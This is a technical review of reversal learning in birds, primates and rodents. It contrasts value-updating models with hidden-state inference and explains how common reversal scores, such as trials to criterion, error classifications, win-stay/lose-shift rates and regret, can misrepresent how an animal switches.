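Another analysis of grackles seems to support the opposite conclusion. Breen and Deffner (2024), in *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion*, compared 32 males and 17 females from three populations. Males needed an average of 35 trials to learn the first preference and females needed 36, but on the reversal males needed 67 and females 81. Males also changed tubes less often during the reversal, 25 times compared with 36 for females.

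Breen and Deffner fitted the same two rules and found that during the reversal α was low and nearly identical in both sexes, while β was higher in males. They call β risk sensitivity because they think a bird with a high β avoids risk by choosing the tube with the better record. Faster reversal is therefore linked to a higher α and a slightly lower β in one analysis, and to a low α and a high β in the other.

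The second result seems unlikely to come from the fitting method. Breen and Deffner estimated separate parameters for acquisition and reversal, but their reversal fit starts from the values that each bird had built up over all its earlier choices. It therefore uses information from before the swap, unlike the single-phase fit that failed in the simulations.

In *Investigating sex differences in learning in a range-expanding bird*, Breen and Deffner also tested the method before analysing the data. In their preregistration, a plan published in advance, they simulated males with an α of 0.11 and a β of 5.0 during reversal, and recovered 0.10 and 5.7. For females, they simulated 0.05 and 3.0 and recovered 0.05 and 2.8. The error for males was towards a lower α and a higher β, but it was small, and the true values lay within the range of uncertainty. A fitting artefact is therefore unlikely to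 explain the whole sex difference.

A small difference in α would be easier to miss. In the same tests, the method detected only differences of 0.03 or more between the sexes, and the birds' average α is about 0.03. Lukas and colleagues estimate that a difference of only 0.014 would account for about 14 trials, the entire gap between males and females. But in the real data, the estimated difference in α during reversal was tightly centred on zero, which counts against a small difference in α as the explanation.

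Breen and Deffner then simulated 5,000 birds of each sex from their fitted parameters. The simulated males took 71 trials to reverse and the females 91. The parameters are therefore enough to produce a male advantage, though it is somewhat larger in the simulation than in the real birds.

The two findings are mostly compatible, because one is about how the same birds change with training and the other is about how two groups of mostly untrained birds differ. The table also shows how a higher β could help males at a low α. Raising β from 4.2 to 6 brings a bird to 85% correct about ten trials sooner, even though its values meet slightly later. On this account, males choose the new tube more consistently than females once they start to prefer it, but they don't give up the old one any earlier. Their greater consistency would also explain why they change tubes less often.

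Breen and Deffner add that the best parameters depend on the environment. They simulated evolution in populations of 300 agents, each making 1,000 choices, over 7,000 generations. Low α and high β did best where the better option rarely changed but often gave no reward. Serial reversal instead has frequent swaps and reliable rewards, so they are not surprised that α rises during training.

The two papers disagree about β. Lukas and colleagues expected a low β to help after a swap and found no connection between β and speed, while Breen and Deffner's explanation requires a high β to help. The calculations above favour a high β, at least when the measure is the number of trials to a strict criterion. Lukas and colleagues' null result is weak evidence against this, because a modest effect of β would be hard to see in 19 birds next to the large effect of α. The two data sets are also not independent,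 because both include birds from Tempe. Only 5 of the 22 Tempe birds in the larger sample were female.

### Learning differently from wins and losses

The basic model treats a reward and a missed reward alike. A common extension uses two learning rates, a win rate for outcomes better than expected and a loss rate for outcomes worse than expected. After a reversal, the loss rate controls how fast the value of the old option falls, and the win rate controls how fast the value of the new one grows. If the untrained grackle had a loss rate of 0.2 instead of 0.03, it would need 9 unrewarded visits instead of 64 to bring the old option's value down to 0.1. An agent with a loss rate near zero would keep valuing an option that no longer gave rewards, however quickly it learned from success.

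When rewards are noisy, a high loss rate makes an agent choose the better option less reliably, because it brings the values of the two options closer together. In an 80/20 task, an agent with equal rates eventually values the options at about 0.8 and 0.2. If its loss rate is four times its win rate, losses have more weight and the values settle around 0.5 and 0.06. The difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.44.

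Changing how outcomes are scored can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues describe models in which a missed reward counts as −1 instead of 0. An empty tube then moves the value towards −1, and the untrained grackle's old value would fall from 0.7 to 0.1 in about 15 visits. They also describe models with a separate learning rate and sensitivity for each option. These are useful if an animal learns about one lever or colour faster than another, but they do not treat wins and losses differently.

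### Updating the option not chosen

In the basic model, the value of an option does not change while the agent chooses something else. Zhu and colleagues start from a version with forgetting, in which the value of an unchosen option shrinks towards zero at the learning rate. Each time the agent tries the old option after a swap and gets no reward, both values shrink by the same proportion. The agent's preference for the old option weakens, but it cannot come to prefer the new option until it has tried it and found a reward. Forgetting helps more at the end of a reversal, because the old option keeps losing value after the agent has stopped choosing it.

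Counterfactual updating is more powerful. The agent also changes the value of the option it didn't choose, according to what it would probably have found there. In the grackle test, an empty dark tube means the food is in the light one, so the light tube's value can rise towards 1 even if the bird doesn't open it. With α still at 0.03, the two values would meet after about 15 trials instead of 36, and the bird would be 85% correct after about 33 instead of 67. Opening either tube would have the same effect, because either one would reveal where the food was.

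Because the agent learns about both options from each outcome, this extension also removes the usual limit on how fast a value-updating agent can reverse. With α at 1, a single empty tube lowers the old option's value to 0 and raises the new option's value to 1. If β is high, the agent then switches at once and stays with the new option, just as win-stay/lose-shift would.

### Repeating choices regardless of value

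Animals and people often repeat a choice simply because they made it before. To allow for this, researchers add a bonus for the previous choice to the softmax rule. Written for two options, it becomes

P(new) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(V_new − V_old) + κs]))

where κ is the strength of the tendency to repeat, and s is 1 if the agent chose the new option last time and −1 if it chose the old one. Zhu and colleagues give a more general form in which several running values add up to decide the choice. If one of them tracks past choices instead of past rewards, the effect of a repeated choice can build up over many trials like a habit.

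With κ at 1, the untrained grackle's chance of trying the new tube right after the swap falls from 7% to 3%. When the two values are equal, it repeats its last choice 73% of the time. This tendency to repeat delays the switch and then helps keep the bird on the new tube, so a single reversal can look more abrupt than the underlying change in value.

Leaving this tendency out of a model can distort the other estimates. An agent that sticks with the old option may appear to have a low α even though its values have changed. The distortion also depends on what the agent repeats. The experimenters shuffled the sides on which the grey tubes stood, so a grackle that kept going to the left would seem to choose colours almost at random, and a model based only on colour would estimate a low β for it.

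### A learning rate that changes

Finally, the learning rate itself can vary. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals learn more about a cue when its recent consequences have surprised them. A simple version updates α after each trial:

new α = (1 − η)·old α + η·|reward − value|

where η sets how quickly the learning rate responds to surprise. Suppose an agent has had so much practice with one option that its value is close to 1 and α has sunk to 0.03. With η at 0.3, the first missed reward lowers the value by only 3%, but it also raises α to 0.32. The second miss removes 32% of what is left and the third 52%. The value is below 0.1 after five misses, whereas with α fixed at 0.03 it would take 76.

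Such an agent changes its values slowly in stable conditions and quickly after a swap, without representing the swap itself. However, it can't tell a swap from bad luck. In an 80/20 task, even an agent with the correct value of 0.8 for the better option has an average absolute error of 0.32, so α would stay near 0.32 when a low α works better.

Models of volatility address this by estimating how often the contingencies change and raising α only when that estimate is high. Timothy Behrens and colleagues reported in 2007 that people do roughly the same, with higher learning rates when reward probabilities kept swapping than when they stayed fixed.

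The grackle fits use one constant α for each pair of phases, so they can't show whether the trained birds learned more from every outcome or had a learning rate that jumped after a surprise. The first few trials after a swap could help distinguish the two. With a constant α, each empty tube removes the same share of the remaining value, while with a surprise-driven α, the second and third empty tubes remove a much larger share than the first.

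## How does inferring a hidden change account for an abrupt switch?

An agent can also adapt to a reversal without relearning anything. If it already knows that one lever is good, the other is bad, and they sometimes swap, it only has to work out which lever is good now. Researchers call this a hidden state because the agent can't observe it directly and has to infer it from rewards. In hidden-state inference, the agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates it after every outcome, and picks the lever that is more likely to be good. It switches when the other lever's probability of being good passes one half, which may take only one or two losses.

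### Updating the belief

The simplest model has two states, one where the left lever is better and one where the right lever is. On each trial, the state flips with a small fixed probability, called the hazard rate (h). *Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* uses a model of this kind, in which one of two boxes is "correct" and the correct box may change on any trial.

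Suppose the agent is pressing the left lever, and let b be its belief that the right one is better. Each trial changes b in two steps. The first is a prediction, which allows for the chance that the state has flipped since the last outcome:

predicted b = (1 − h)·b + h·(1 − b)

The second is a correction, which uses Bayes' rule to weigh each state by how well it explains the outcome. After a loss on the left lever, with 80/20 rewards, the correction is

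new b = 0.8·predicted b / [0.8·predicted b + 0.2·(1 − predicted b)]

The chance of a loss on the left lever is 0.8 if the right lever is better and 0.2 if the left one is. The chance of a reward on the left lever is 0.2 if the right lever is better and 0.8 if the left one is.

Suppose an agent with a hazard rate of 0.05 was sure the left lever was better. It predicts a flip with probability 0.05. One loss raises this belief to about 0.17, so the agent stays. The next prediction step raises it to 0.21, and a second loss raises it to 0.51. The right lever is now slightly more likely to be better, so the agent switches. If a reward had come between the two losses, the belief would have reached only 0.32, and the agent would have stayed.

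When one lever always gives a reward and the other never does, a single loss on the previously rewarded lever makes the agent certain that the rewards have flipped, provided it thinks a flip is possible. The agent then goes straight to the other lever, even if that lever gave nothing the last time the agent tried it.

The switch is abrupt partly because the second loss shifts the belief more than the first. In the 80/20 example, the first loss adds 0.12 to the belief and the second adds 0.30. By contrast, in a value-updating model with a constant learning rate, each consecutive loss lowers the value by less than the one before.

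This agent behaves much like one that switches after two losses in a row, but the two differ just after a switch. The inferring agent has moved to the right lever with a belief of only 0.51, so it returns to the left after a single loss. It needs two rewards in a row on the right lever before a loss there no longer makes it switch. The agent with the fixed rule always waits for two losses, however uncertain the last switch was.

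### Stubborn and jumpy agents

The agent's behaviour depends on its assumptions about reward noise and the hazard rate. The table gives how many losses in a row make an agent switch if it starts out sure that its current option is better.

| Assumed rewards | Assumed hazard rate | Losses before switching |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | anything above 0 | 1 |
| 99/1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 80/20 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 80/20 | 0.05 | 2 |
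| 80/20 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 70/30 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 60/40 | 0.05 | 6 |

An agent that wrongly assumes 60/40 rewards on a 100/0 task tries the unrewarded option six times before leaving it. An agent that assumes 99/1 rewards on an 80/20 task switches too soon, leaving after every loss just as win-stay/lose-shift would.

An agent that thinks reversals never happen is especially slow to switch. Suppose it starts an 80/20 task with no preference and gets 16 rewards and 4 losses from the left lever. Each reward multiplies the odds that the left lever is better by four, and each loss divides them by four, so the odds reach 4¹², or about 17 million to one. After a reversal, the agent needs 12 more losses than rewards before it is undecided again, which takes about 20 trials on average. A hazard rate above zero limits how high the odds can climb, because the agent always allows for the chance that the state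 has just flipped.

Even this slow agent would switch abruptly when it did switch. An agent that switches late may therefore still be inferring a hidden state, but with the wrong assumptions.

### Monkeys that expect a reversal

Costa and colleagues (2015) looked for abrupt switches in three rhesus monkeys with long practice at reversals. Bindas (2021), in *Expected Uncertainty Drives Phasic and Tonic Exploration in Rhesus Macaques*, reanalysed their data. The monkeys chose between two coloured shapes by looking at one, and sometimes got apple juice. In each block of 80 trials, the two shapes' chances of reward were 80% and 20%, 70% and 30%, or 60% and 40%. These chances swapped once, on a random trial between 30 and 50, no matter how well the monkey was doing. Training took 10 to 14 days and began with deterministic rewards. Each monkey then completed at least 370 blocks without drugs, plus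 others after taking drugs that affect dopamine.

To estimate when a monkey switched, Costa and colleagues fitted a model to its choices alone. They assumed that the monkey preferred one shape, changed its preference once, and occasionally chose the shape it did not prefer. When they lined up the blocks by the estimated switch, they found that the monkeys moved quickly from one shape to the other. They concluded that the monkeys were not simply updating values.

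The sharpness of that curve is weaker evidence of an abrupt switch than it looks. The model places the switch where the choices change most, and lining up blocks at that point makes even gradual learning look more abrupt.

A comparison with an ideal observer is more informative. The ideal observer is a calculation that applies Bayes' rule to every choice and outcome, using the true structure of the task. The monkeys tended to switch just after the ideal observer's evidence for a swap had peaked. With noisier rewards, they switched on weaker evidence. Bindas found that, on average, they switched before the ideal observer's estimate of when the swap happened, and that the gap was largest with 60/40 rewards.

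The monkeys may have switched early because they knew roughly when to expect the swap. The ideal observer treated every trial in the block as equally likely, but the swap always came between trials 30 and 50. For an agent that knows this, the hazard rate is zero before trial 30 and 1 in 21 at trial 30. If the swap still hasn't happened, the rate rises to 1 in 11 at trial 40 and 1 in 2 at trial 49. Such an agent should treat two losses as bad luck at trial 20 but as a possible sign of the swap at trial 45. It should also rely more on timing when the rewards are noisy, because each outcome then carries less information.

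Costa and colleagues found that the monkeys expected a swap near the middle of the block. They expected it more strongly after haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, than after a placebo or levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine. Bindas found a related effect of haloperidol using a different measure, but neither drug changed how early the monkeys switched relative to the ideal observer.

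### How the expectation develops

Jang, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Frontal Cortical and Medial-Temporal Lobe Brain Areas*, asked how monkeys come to expect reversals. They analysed the choices of 89 macaques on a deterministic task with repeated reversals. The macaques included a control group and 12 groups with damage to different parts of the brain. In their model, whether a monkey switches depends on the evidence in the current block and on its prior belief in reversals, a belief that changes from block to block.

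This could explain Harlow's learning sets, the improvement that monkeys show over hundreds of problems. Suppose a monkey on a 100/0 task allows for a little noise by assuming that rewards are 90/10. If it thinks the chance of a flip is 0.001 per trial, it needs four losses in a row before it switches. At 0.02 it needs two, and at 0.15 it needs one. The monkey could therefore progress to one-trial reversal by learning that reversals are common, without changing how it uses evidence. This explanation depends on the assumed noise, because a monkey that was certain of 100/0 rewards would switch after one loss from the start.

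All the groups reversed faster with experience, and Jang and colleagues estimate that the groups updated their prior beliefs at the same rate. Differences in the prior beliefs they started with accounted for the differences in their performance. Jang and colleagues conclude that the amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex help set an animal's initial belief about how stable rewards are.

If so, a brain-damaged monkey that reverses slowly may learn from reversals as well as any other monkey, but from a worse starting point. The evidence that all groups learned at the same rate is limited because the groups averaged only about seven animals. The researchers also had to infer the prior from the monkeys' choices, so anything else that slowed a group's early reversals could be mistaken for a stronger belief in stability.

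### Signals in the brain

If monkeys keep a running estimate of whether a reversal has happened, their brain activity should reflect it. In *Prefrontal Cortex Predicts State Switches during Reversal Learning*, Bartolo and Averbeck (2020) recorded up to 1,000 neurons at once in two macaques' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The monkeys' choices again suggested that they switched rapidly, and the researchers could accurately identify the switches from the neurons' activity.

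*Neurons of the prefrontal cortex encode a representation of a Bayesian belief* (Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on this project, describes two kinds of block. In some blocks, one picture was more rewarding wherever it appeared, while in others, one side of the screen was more rewarding whichever picture was there. The monkeys had to discover which kind of block they were in and which picture or side was better. As in the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the better option changed once between trials 30 and 50. After extensive training, the monkeys could expect the change but not know exactly when it would come.

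Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) reanalyzed these recordings in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*. There were eight sessions, with 573 to 1,023 neurons each, and the reward probabilities were 70% for one option and 30% for the other. The researchers looked for a pattern of activity across the neurons that followed the probability of a reversal, as calculated by an ideal observer. The signal rose after a missed reward, fell after a reward and peaked on the trial when the monkey switched. They could predict its level on the next trial fairly well by taking its current level and adding a step up or down that depended on the latest outcome. After the switch, the signal fell regardless of the outcome.

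A belief in a reversal should behave roughly this way. But Kim and colleagues found the signal by searching for activity that matched the ideal observer's probability, so some resemblance was inevitable. The peak at the switch could also reflect simple indecision, because in a value-updating agent, the two options are closest in value around the switch.

*Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that activity in the macaque hippocampus continually followed the probability of a reversal. Activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus reflected both changes of hidden state and the values of the choices. The researchers then used ultrasound to disrupt each of the three areas briefly, and each disruption impaired reversal in a different way. This shows that the areas contribute to reversal, but it does not prove that the animals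 were using the belief signal itself, since disrupting an area affects everything else it does. The results also suggest that a monkey may keep track of values and hidden states at the same time.

### Mice and rats

Recent experiments suggest that mice, too, have expectations about when rewards will change. Murphy, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Change point estimation by the mouse medial frontal cortex*, trained 31 mice to lick a left or a right spout for water. One spout gave water 70% of the time and the other 10%. The spouts swapped probabilities after a mouse had chosen the better one ten times and then completed a random number of further trials, up to 30. With these probabilities, a reward multiplies the odds that the chosen spout is the better one by seven, while an unrewarded choice divides them by only three.

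Murphy and colleagues focused on 7,396 blocks in which the mice had adapted quickly to the previous swap. When the random part of a block was long, the mice chose the better spout less often just before the swap, and then adapted faster after it. A model based only on past rewards would not be expected to show the drop before the swap, because the rewards had not changed yet. A model that combines belief updating with a tendency to repeat earlier choices fitted the choices well. Murphy and colleagues conclude that mice learn the structure of the task and anticipate the change.

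If that is right, the mice learned the structure only roughly. After the ten correct choices, the chance of a swap stayed close to 1 in 11 per trial for most of the remaining trials and rose only near the 30-trial limit. A long wait therefore gave the mice little reason to expect a swap on the next trial. They behaved as if that chance rose steadily, or they may simply have become more inclined to try the other spout the longer a block went on.

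In nine mice, the researchers damaged part of the medial frontal cortex on one side of the brain. When the better spout was on the damaged side, these mice chose the worse spout more often before a swap, especially in long blocks. Murphy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the mice overestimated the hazard rate.

An animal can also use a belief about the hidden state to decide how fast to update its values. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, studied this in 347 rats. A tone signalled the size of the water reward on offer, and the researchers measured how quickly the rat started each trial, rather than a choice between two options. Some blocks offered only the three smallest of five rewards, some only the three largest, and mixed blocks offered all five. The rats started sooner when recent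 rewards had been large, suggesting they kept a running average. They updated this average faster in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten.

A learning rate driven by surprise does not explain why the rats learned faster early in mixed blocks. These blocks contain large and small rewards throughout, so the surprises are about as big at the end as at the beginning. But the rat is uncertain about which block it is in mostly at the beginning. Mah and colleagues therefore tested a model in which the learning rate depends on how much the latest offer changes the rat's belief about the block. The model predicted the faster early learning. It also correctly predicted that, after prediction errors of the same size, the rats would change their behaviour more when the belief had changed more.

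The rats thus seem to have updated values gradually, but at a speed set by what they inferred about a hidden state. This makes it harder to sort animals into slow relearners and flexible switchers.

### Experience and departures from the ideal

Most animals that behave as if they infer hidden states have had a lot of practice. In *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, two monkeys saw eight pictures, some followed by reward and others by punishment, and the researchers occasionally reversed all the outcomes at once. After extensive training, the monkeys always responded incorrectly to the first picture after a reversal, then usually responded correctly to the other seven. Learning about each picture separately could not explain how a single error changed their responses to pictures they had not yet seen since the reversal.

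The two-state model explains why such practice might be necessary. An agent can apply Bayes' rule to a loss only if it already knows that there are two states, that the rewards swap completely between them, and roughly how often they switch. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* explicitly assumes this knowledge in its inference model, where five pictures are worth 1 to 5 in one state and 5 to 1 in the other, and the monkey knows both patterns. One surprising outcome can then change the monkey's estimates of all five values at once. A newcomer to the task would first have to learn the two patterns, perhaps by updating values gradually.

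Practice does not always produce such expectations. In *Layer-specific cortical dynamics during transitions from error monitoring to decision execution*, animals learned to respond to some sounds and ignore others, and the researchers reversed the sounds at fixed intervals. Each reversal hurt performance less than the one before, but the animals kept making perseverative errors right after the reversals and usually took five or six sessions to recover. The researchers conclude that the animals reacted to feedback and had not learned to predict the reversals. A rising learning rate, like the one estimated in the trained grackles, could also produce this improvement.

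Even well-trained animals fall short of the ideal observer, as Le and colleagues' mice did on a 100/0 task. Costa and colleagues' monkeys still occasionally chose the worse shape in the last 20 trials of a block, after the block's only swap, and did so more often when rewards were noisy.

Bindas argues that these late errors are a form of exploration, partly because they were more likely when the monkey's estimated reward rate was low. But an ideal observer would learn just as much in this task by staying with the shape it thought was better, because the two shapes had mirror-image rewards and a loss on one was exactly as informative as a reward on the other. If the errors were exploration, the monkeys had probably not fully learned that the two shapes' rewards were linked.

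## What do the usual reversal scores count, and what do they miss?

Value updating and hidden-state inference predict different patterns of switching from the old choice to the new one, but most studies summarize the switch with a few counts, such as how many trials the animal needed or how many errors it made.

Agents can make the same number of errors in different patterns. Suppose two agents are doing a 100/0 task with two levers, and the rewards are swapped. After the swap, agent A presses the previously rewarded lever on trials 1 to 6 and never again. Agent B presses it on trials 1, 3, 6, 9, 13 and 16. Both make six errors, but A seems to switch late and abruptly, while B seems to relearn slowly. A single reversal couldn't prove either interpretation.

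### Trials to criterion

A standard score is the number of trials an agent takes to reach criterion after the reversal. A late switch raises it, and so do errors after the switch. The gap between A and B depends heavily on which criterion the experimenter picks:

| Criterion | Fewest possible trials | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct in a row | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 of the last 10 correct | 8 or 10 | 14 | 19 |
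| 10 correct in a row | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 17 of the last 20 correct | 17 or 20 | 23 | 26 |

The larger minimum applies if the experimenter requires a full set of trials. No choice is obviously right, and *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* calls its own criterion of eight correct responses in a row arbitrary.

The built-in minimum also makes differences between agents look proportionally smaller. Under the 17-of-20 rule, an agent that makes at least three errors in a row and then switches permanently needs 17 more trials to pass. If A had persisted twice as long, for 12 trials instead of 6, its score would have risen only from 23 to 29. In the spider monkey experiment, a monkey needed at least three sessions of ten trials, however quickly it reversed.

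The lowest possible score can be misleading too. Renström, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Dependent Effects of “Too Little and Too Much” Medial Prefrontal Activity*, required rats to make ten correct presses in a row, and in one experiment some rats passed in exactly ten. These rats must have pressed the newly rewarded lever on the first trial after the swap, before a missed reward could reveal the change. They may have learned when to expect the swap, since it always followed 20 reminder trials with the old lever, or they may have just happened to try the other lever. Their scores don't measure how they would have reacted to a missed reward.

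Some researchers instead fix the number of trials and count how many reversals an animal completes. Luck can inflate this count. *Separating Probability and Reversal Learning in a Novel Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task* simulates an animal that presses two levers at random, where the levers swap roles after eight correct presses in a row. In 400 trials, it completes at least one reversal 55% of the time and at least two 18% of the time. Mice in an earlier experiment averaged between one and two per session at their peak, which is not much better than random pressing.

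### Agents that never reach criterion

An agent that never reaches criterion has no score, and leaving it out makes its group look better. In *From learning to reversal learning*, fish of three species had up to 200 trials to learn each preference and another 200 to reverse it. Across three tasks, the fish that had learned a first preference began 12 reversals and completed one, which took 40 trials. Averaging only the completed reversals would give these fish a score of 40 trials, the same as the trained grackles' median.

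Statisticians call the other 11 scores censored, because the researcher knows only that the true number lies above the limit. Recording them as 200 would still make the fish look too fast. *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task* instead uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It compares how quickly the share of animals yet to reach criterion falls in each group, so an unfinished animal still counts as one that needed more than the limit. This works well when testing stops at a fixed trial, but less well when animals quit, because those animals may be the ones that were struggling.

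Censoring can also hide the effect of a harder task. In the mouse experiment with increasingly noisy rewards, all 12 mice learned the first 80/20 preference, but only two completed the final 60/40 reversal. Days to criterion did not differ significantly between stages, but they were counted only for the mice that passed each stage. The growing difficulty appeared instead as a drop in the number of mice that passed.

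Even one missing animal can matter in a small sample. Logan (2016), in *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors*, looked for links between reversal and other traits in the eight Santa Barbara grackles. Batido, the bird that did not complete the reversal, was by far the most persistent on a separate stick-tool task. He landed on the table or touched the equipment 4,047 times, compared with 1,114 for the next bird. Logan had to leave out Batido, the bird most likely to reveal a correlation between flexibility and persistence, and found no correlation among the others.

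Researchers who test artificial agents have the same problem. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems (2023)* describes a recovery score that measures how much experience a system needs to regain its earlier performance after a change. The score works only if the system eventually recovers, and some never do.

### Subtracting the original learning

The difference score that Logan used, reversal trials minus acquisition trials, is meant to correct for slow learning in general, but slow acquisition improves the score as much as fast reversal does. If A and B each took 20 trials to learn the first preference, their difference scores under the 17-of-20 rule are 3 and 6. If B took 30 trials instead, its score is −4, and it looks more flexible than A.

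The difference also contains the noise of both phases. A score's reliability is the share of its variation between individuals that reflects real differences. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives a formula for the reliability of a difference:

reliability of difference = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and c is the correlation between them. If both scores have a reliability of 0.8 and their correlation is 0.6, the reliability of their difference is only 0.5. As *The reliability paradox* explains, subtraction removes much of the real variation that the two scores share, so noise makes up a larger part of what is left.

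This version of the formula assumes that both scores vary by the same amount. In Logan's grackles, reversal scores varied roughly three times as much as acquisition scores. With that ratio, the same reliabilities and correlation would give the difference score a reliability of about 0.69. Subtracting then loses less reliability, but it also corrects less for acquisition, because the difference is mostly the reversal score. Reporting both scores is usually more informative than reporting only their difference.

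### Perseverative and regressive errors

A plain error count ignores the order of the errors, so an agent that is slow to abandon the old option can get the same score as one that switches but can't settle on the new option. Researchers therefore separate perseverative errors, made before the agent has switched, from regressive errors, which are returns to the old option afterwards. The first agent makes more perseverative errors, and the second makes more regressive errors.

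It is difficult to decide when an agent has switched. D'Cruz, Mosconi and colleagues (2016), in *Alterations in the functional neural circuitry supporting flexible choice behavior*, treated the first choice of the newly correct option as the switch. By this rule, A makes six perseverative errors and no regressive ones, while B makes one perseverative error and five regressive ones. With two options, the perseverative count equals the length of the first run on the old option.

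That run of old-lever choices can end by chance. Suppose a slow relearner tries the new lever on a random 10% of trials before it has learned anything about the swap. Its first run will average nine trials, with a standard deviation of about nine, so a single reversal gives a very rough estimate of how persistently an agent chooses the old option.

Renström and colleagues used a rule that allows an occasional press of the new lever. They divided the responses into blocks of 16 and counted errors as perseverative until a block contained fewer than ten errors. A and B both make fewer than ten errors, all in the first block, so they get identical scores, whereas A would count as the perseverative agent under D'Cruz and colleagues' rule.

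Other papers use different rules to identify perseveration. *Ongoing behavioral state information signaled in the lateral habenula guides choice flexibility* leaves out the first trial, because the rat cannot yet know about the swap, and looks for blocks of four trials with at least three choices of the old option. *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* counts runs of two or more errors anywhere in the reversal phase. *Assessing cognitive flexibility in mice using a custom-built touchscreen chamber* classifies a whole session as perseverative if at most 40% of its choices are correct.

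| Rule for perseverative errors | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the first choice of the new option | 6 | 1 |
| Errors until a block of 16 has fewer than 10 | same as B | same as A |
| Errors in blocks of four with at least 3 old choices, after trial 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Errors in runs of two or more | 6 | 0 |
| Errors in a 30-trial session with at most 40% correct | 0 | 0 |

Coarse classification rules work well for animals that learn slowly. The touchscreen mice made about 600 errors on their first reversal, so classifying by session still left plenty of detail. Renström and colleagues tried several rules on their rats and reached similar conclusions with each, which suggests that the choice of rule matters most when reversals are short.

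Their results also show that the split can be useful. A drug that suppressed activity in the rats' medial prefrontal cortex impaired early reversals and increased perseverative errors. A drug that reduced inhibition there impaired late reversals, making the rats less likely to stay after a reward or to switch after going unrewarded. A count of trials to criterion would have shown that both drugs could slow reversal, but not that they changed behaviour in different ways.

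No counting rule explains why an animal makes a perseverative error. In *The rat's not for turning*, Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015) point out that an animal may choose the old option because it still expects a reward there, or because it has learned to avoid the other option, a tendency they call learned non-reward. In a two-option test, both tendencies lead the animal to press the old lever instead of the new one, so the errors look the same.

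Experimenters can separate the two explanations by replacing one of the options at the reversal. If an animal still avoids the formerly unrewarded option when the other option is unfamiliar, attachment to the previously rewarded option can't be the reason. Adding a third or fourth option also helps, according to Izquierdo and colleagues, because experimenters can then distinguish returns to the previously rewarded option from errors made while searching for the newly rewarded one.

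Some researchers use "perseveration" more broadly, for a tendency to repeat any recent choice. Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, found that this tendency influenced their mice's choices more than three times as much as past rewards did. In simulations, reducing it lowered the reward rate, because the mice learned so weakly from rewards that repeating recent choices helped. An animal can therefore perseverate in this sense while choosing correctly, as A does from trial 7 onward.

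### Win-stay and lose-shift rates

Two further scores measure what the agent does after each outcome:

win-stay rate = repeated choices after a reward / number of rewards

lose-shift rate = changed choices after a missed reward / number of missed rewards

Over the first 20 trials, A has a win-stay rate of 100% and a lose-shift rate of 17%. B's rates are 64% and 100%. B leaves the old lever after every missed reward, but it also leaves the new lever after five of its 14 rewards. Judged by lose-shift rate alone, B would look like the ideal agent.

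The rates also depend on how many trials are counted. Over 100 trials, B's win-stay rate rises to 95%, simply because it has stopped making errors. To avoid mixing early and late performance, *The development of FEDUPP* (Yao, Libster and colleagues, 2026) calculated both rates separately for the first ten and last ten food pellets in each block of 25.

With noisy rewards, a high lose-shift rate can indicate poor performance. On an 80/20 task, a rule that switches after two losses in a row earns more than win-stay/lose-shift, but its long-run lose-shift rate between reversals is only about 24%. *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* therefore separates losses that follow a wrong choice, after which the subject should switch, from misleading losses that follow a right choice, after which the subject should stay.

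Some laboratories count only shifts that follow a misleading loss. *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors* defines a lose-shift as a move to the worse lever right after an unrewarded press of the better one. A high rate by this definition always means more mistakes. On a 100/0 task the rate is undefined, because the better lever always gives a reward. A high lose-shift rate can therefore mean opposite things in different papers.

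The rates can also make an agent look sensitive to outcomes when it isn't. On an 80/20 task, an agent that picks the better option on a random 90% of trials, regardless of what happens, has a win-stay rate of 88% and a lose-shift rate of 35%. It appears to respond to rewards because most of them come from the better option, which it was likely to choose again anyway.

### Regret and total reward

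Regret measures what errors cost. On each trial, the researcher subtracts the expected reward of the chosen option from that of the best option, then adds up the differences. With two options, this comes to

regret = number of errors × difference in reward probability

Over the first 20 trials, A and B each have a regret of 6. If they made the same choices with 80/20 rewards, each would have a regret of 3.6. *Semantic Bandits (2026)*, which tests language models, divides regret by the largest amount possible. Both agents would then score 0.30 in either task.

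Which agent looks better depends on how many trials are counted. After five trials, A has a regret of 5 and B has 2. After ten, A has 6 and B has 4, and after twenty they are equal. Counting only the first five or ten trials makes B look better, even though A stops making errors ten trials earlier.

The researcher also needs a suitable benchmark. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits (2022)* uses dynamic regret, which compares the agent with whichever option is best at each moment. Comparing it with the best single option over the whole test can hide a failure to adapt. If each lever is better for half the trials, an agent that never switches has no regret by that measure, because it does as well as any fixed choice.

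The dynamic benchmark switches at the moment of the swap, before an agent relying on outcomes could know about it, so some regret is unavoidable. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits (2023)* gives an example in which even an optimal agent's regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of trials. It is fairer to compare an agent's regret with that of an ideal observer on the same task.

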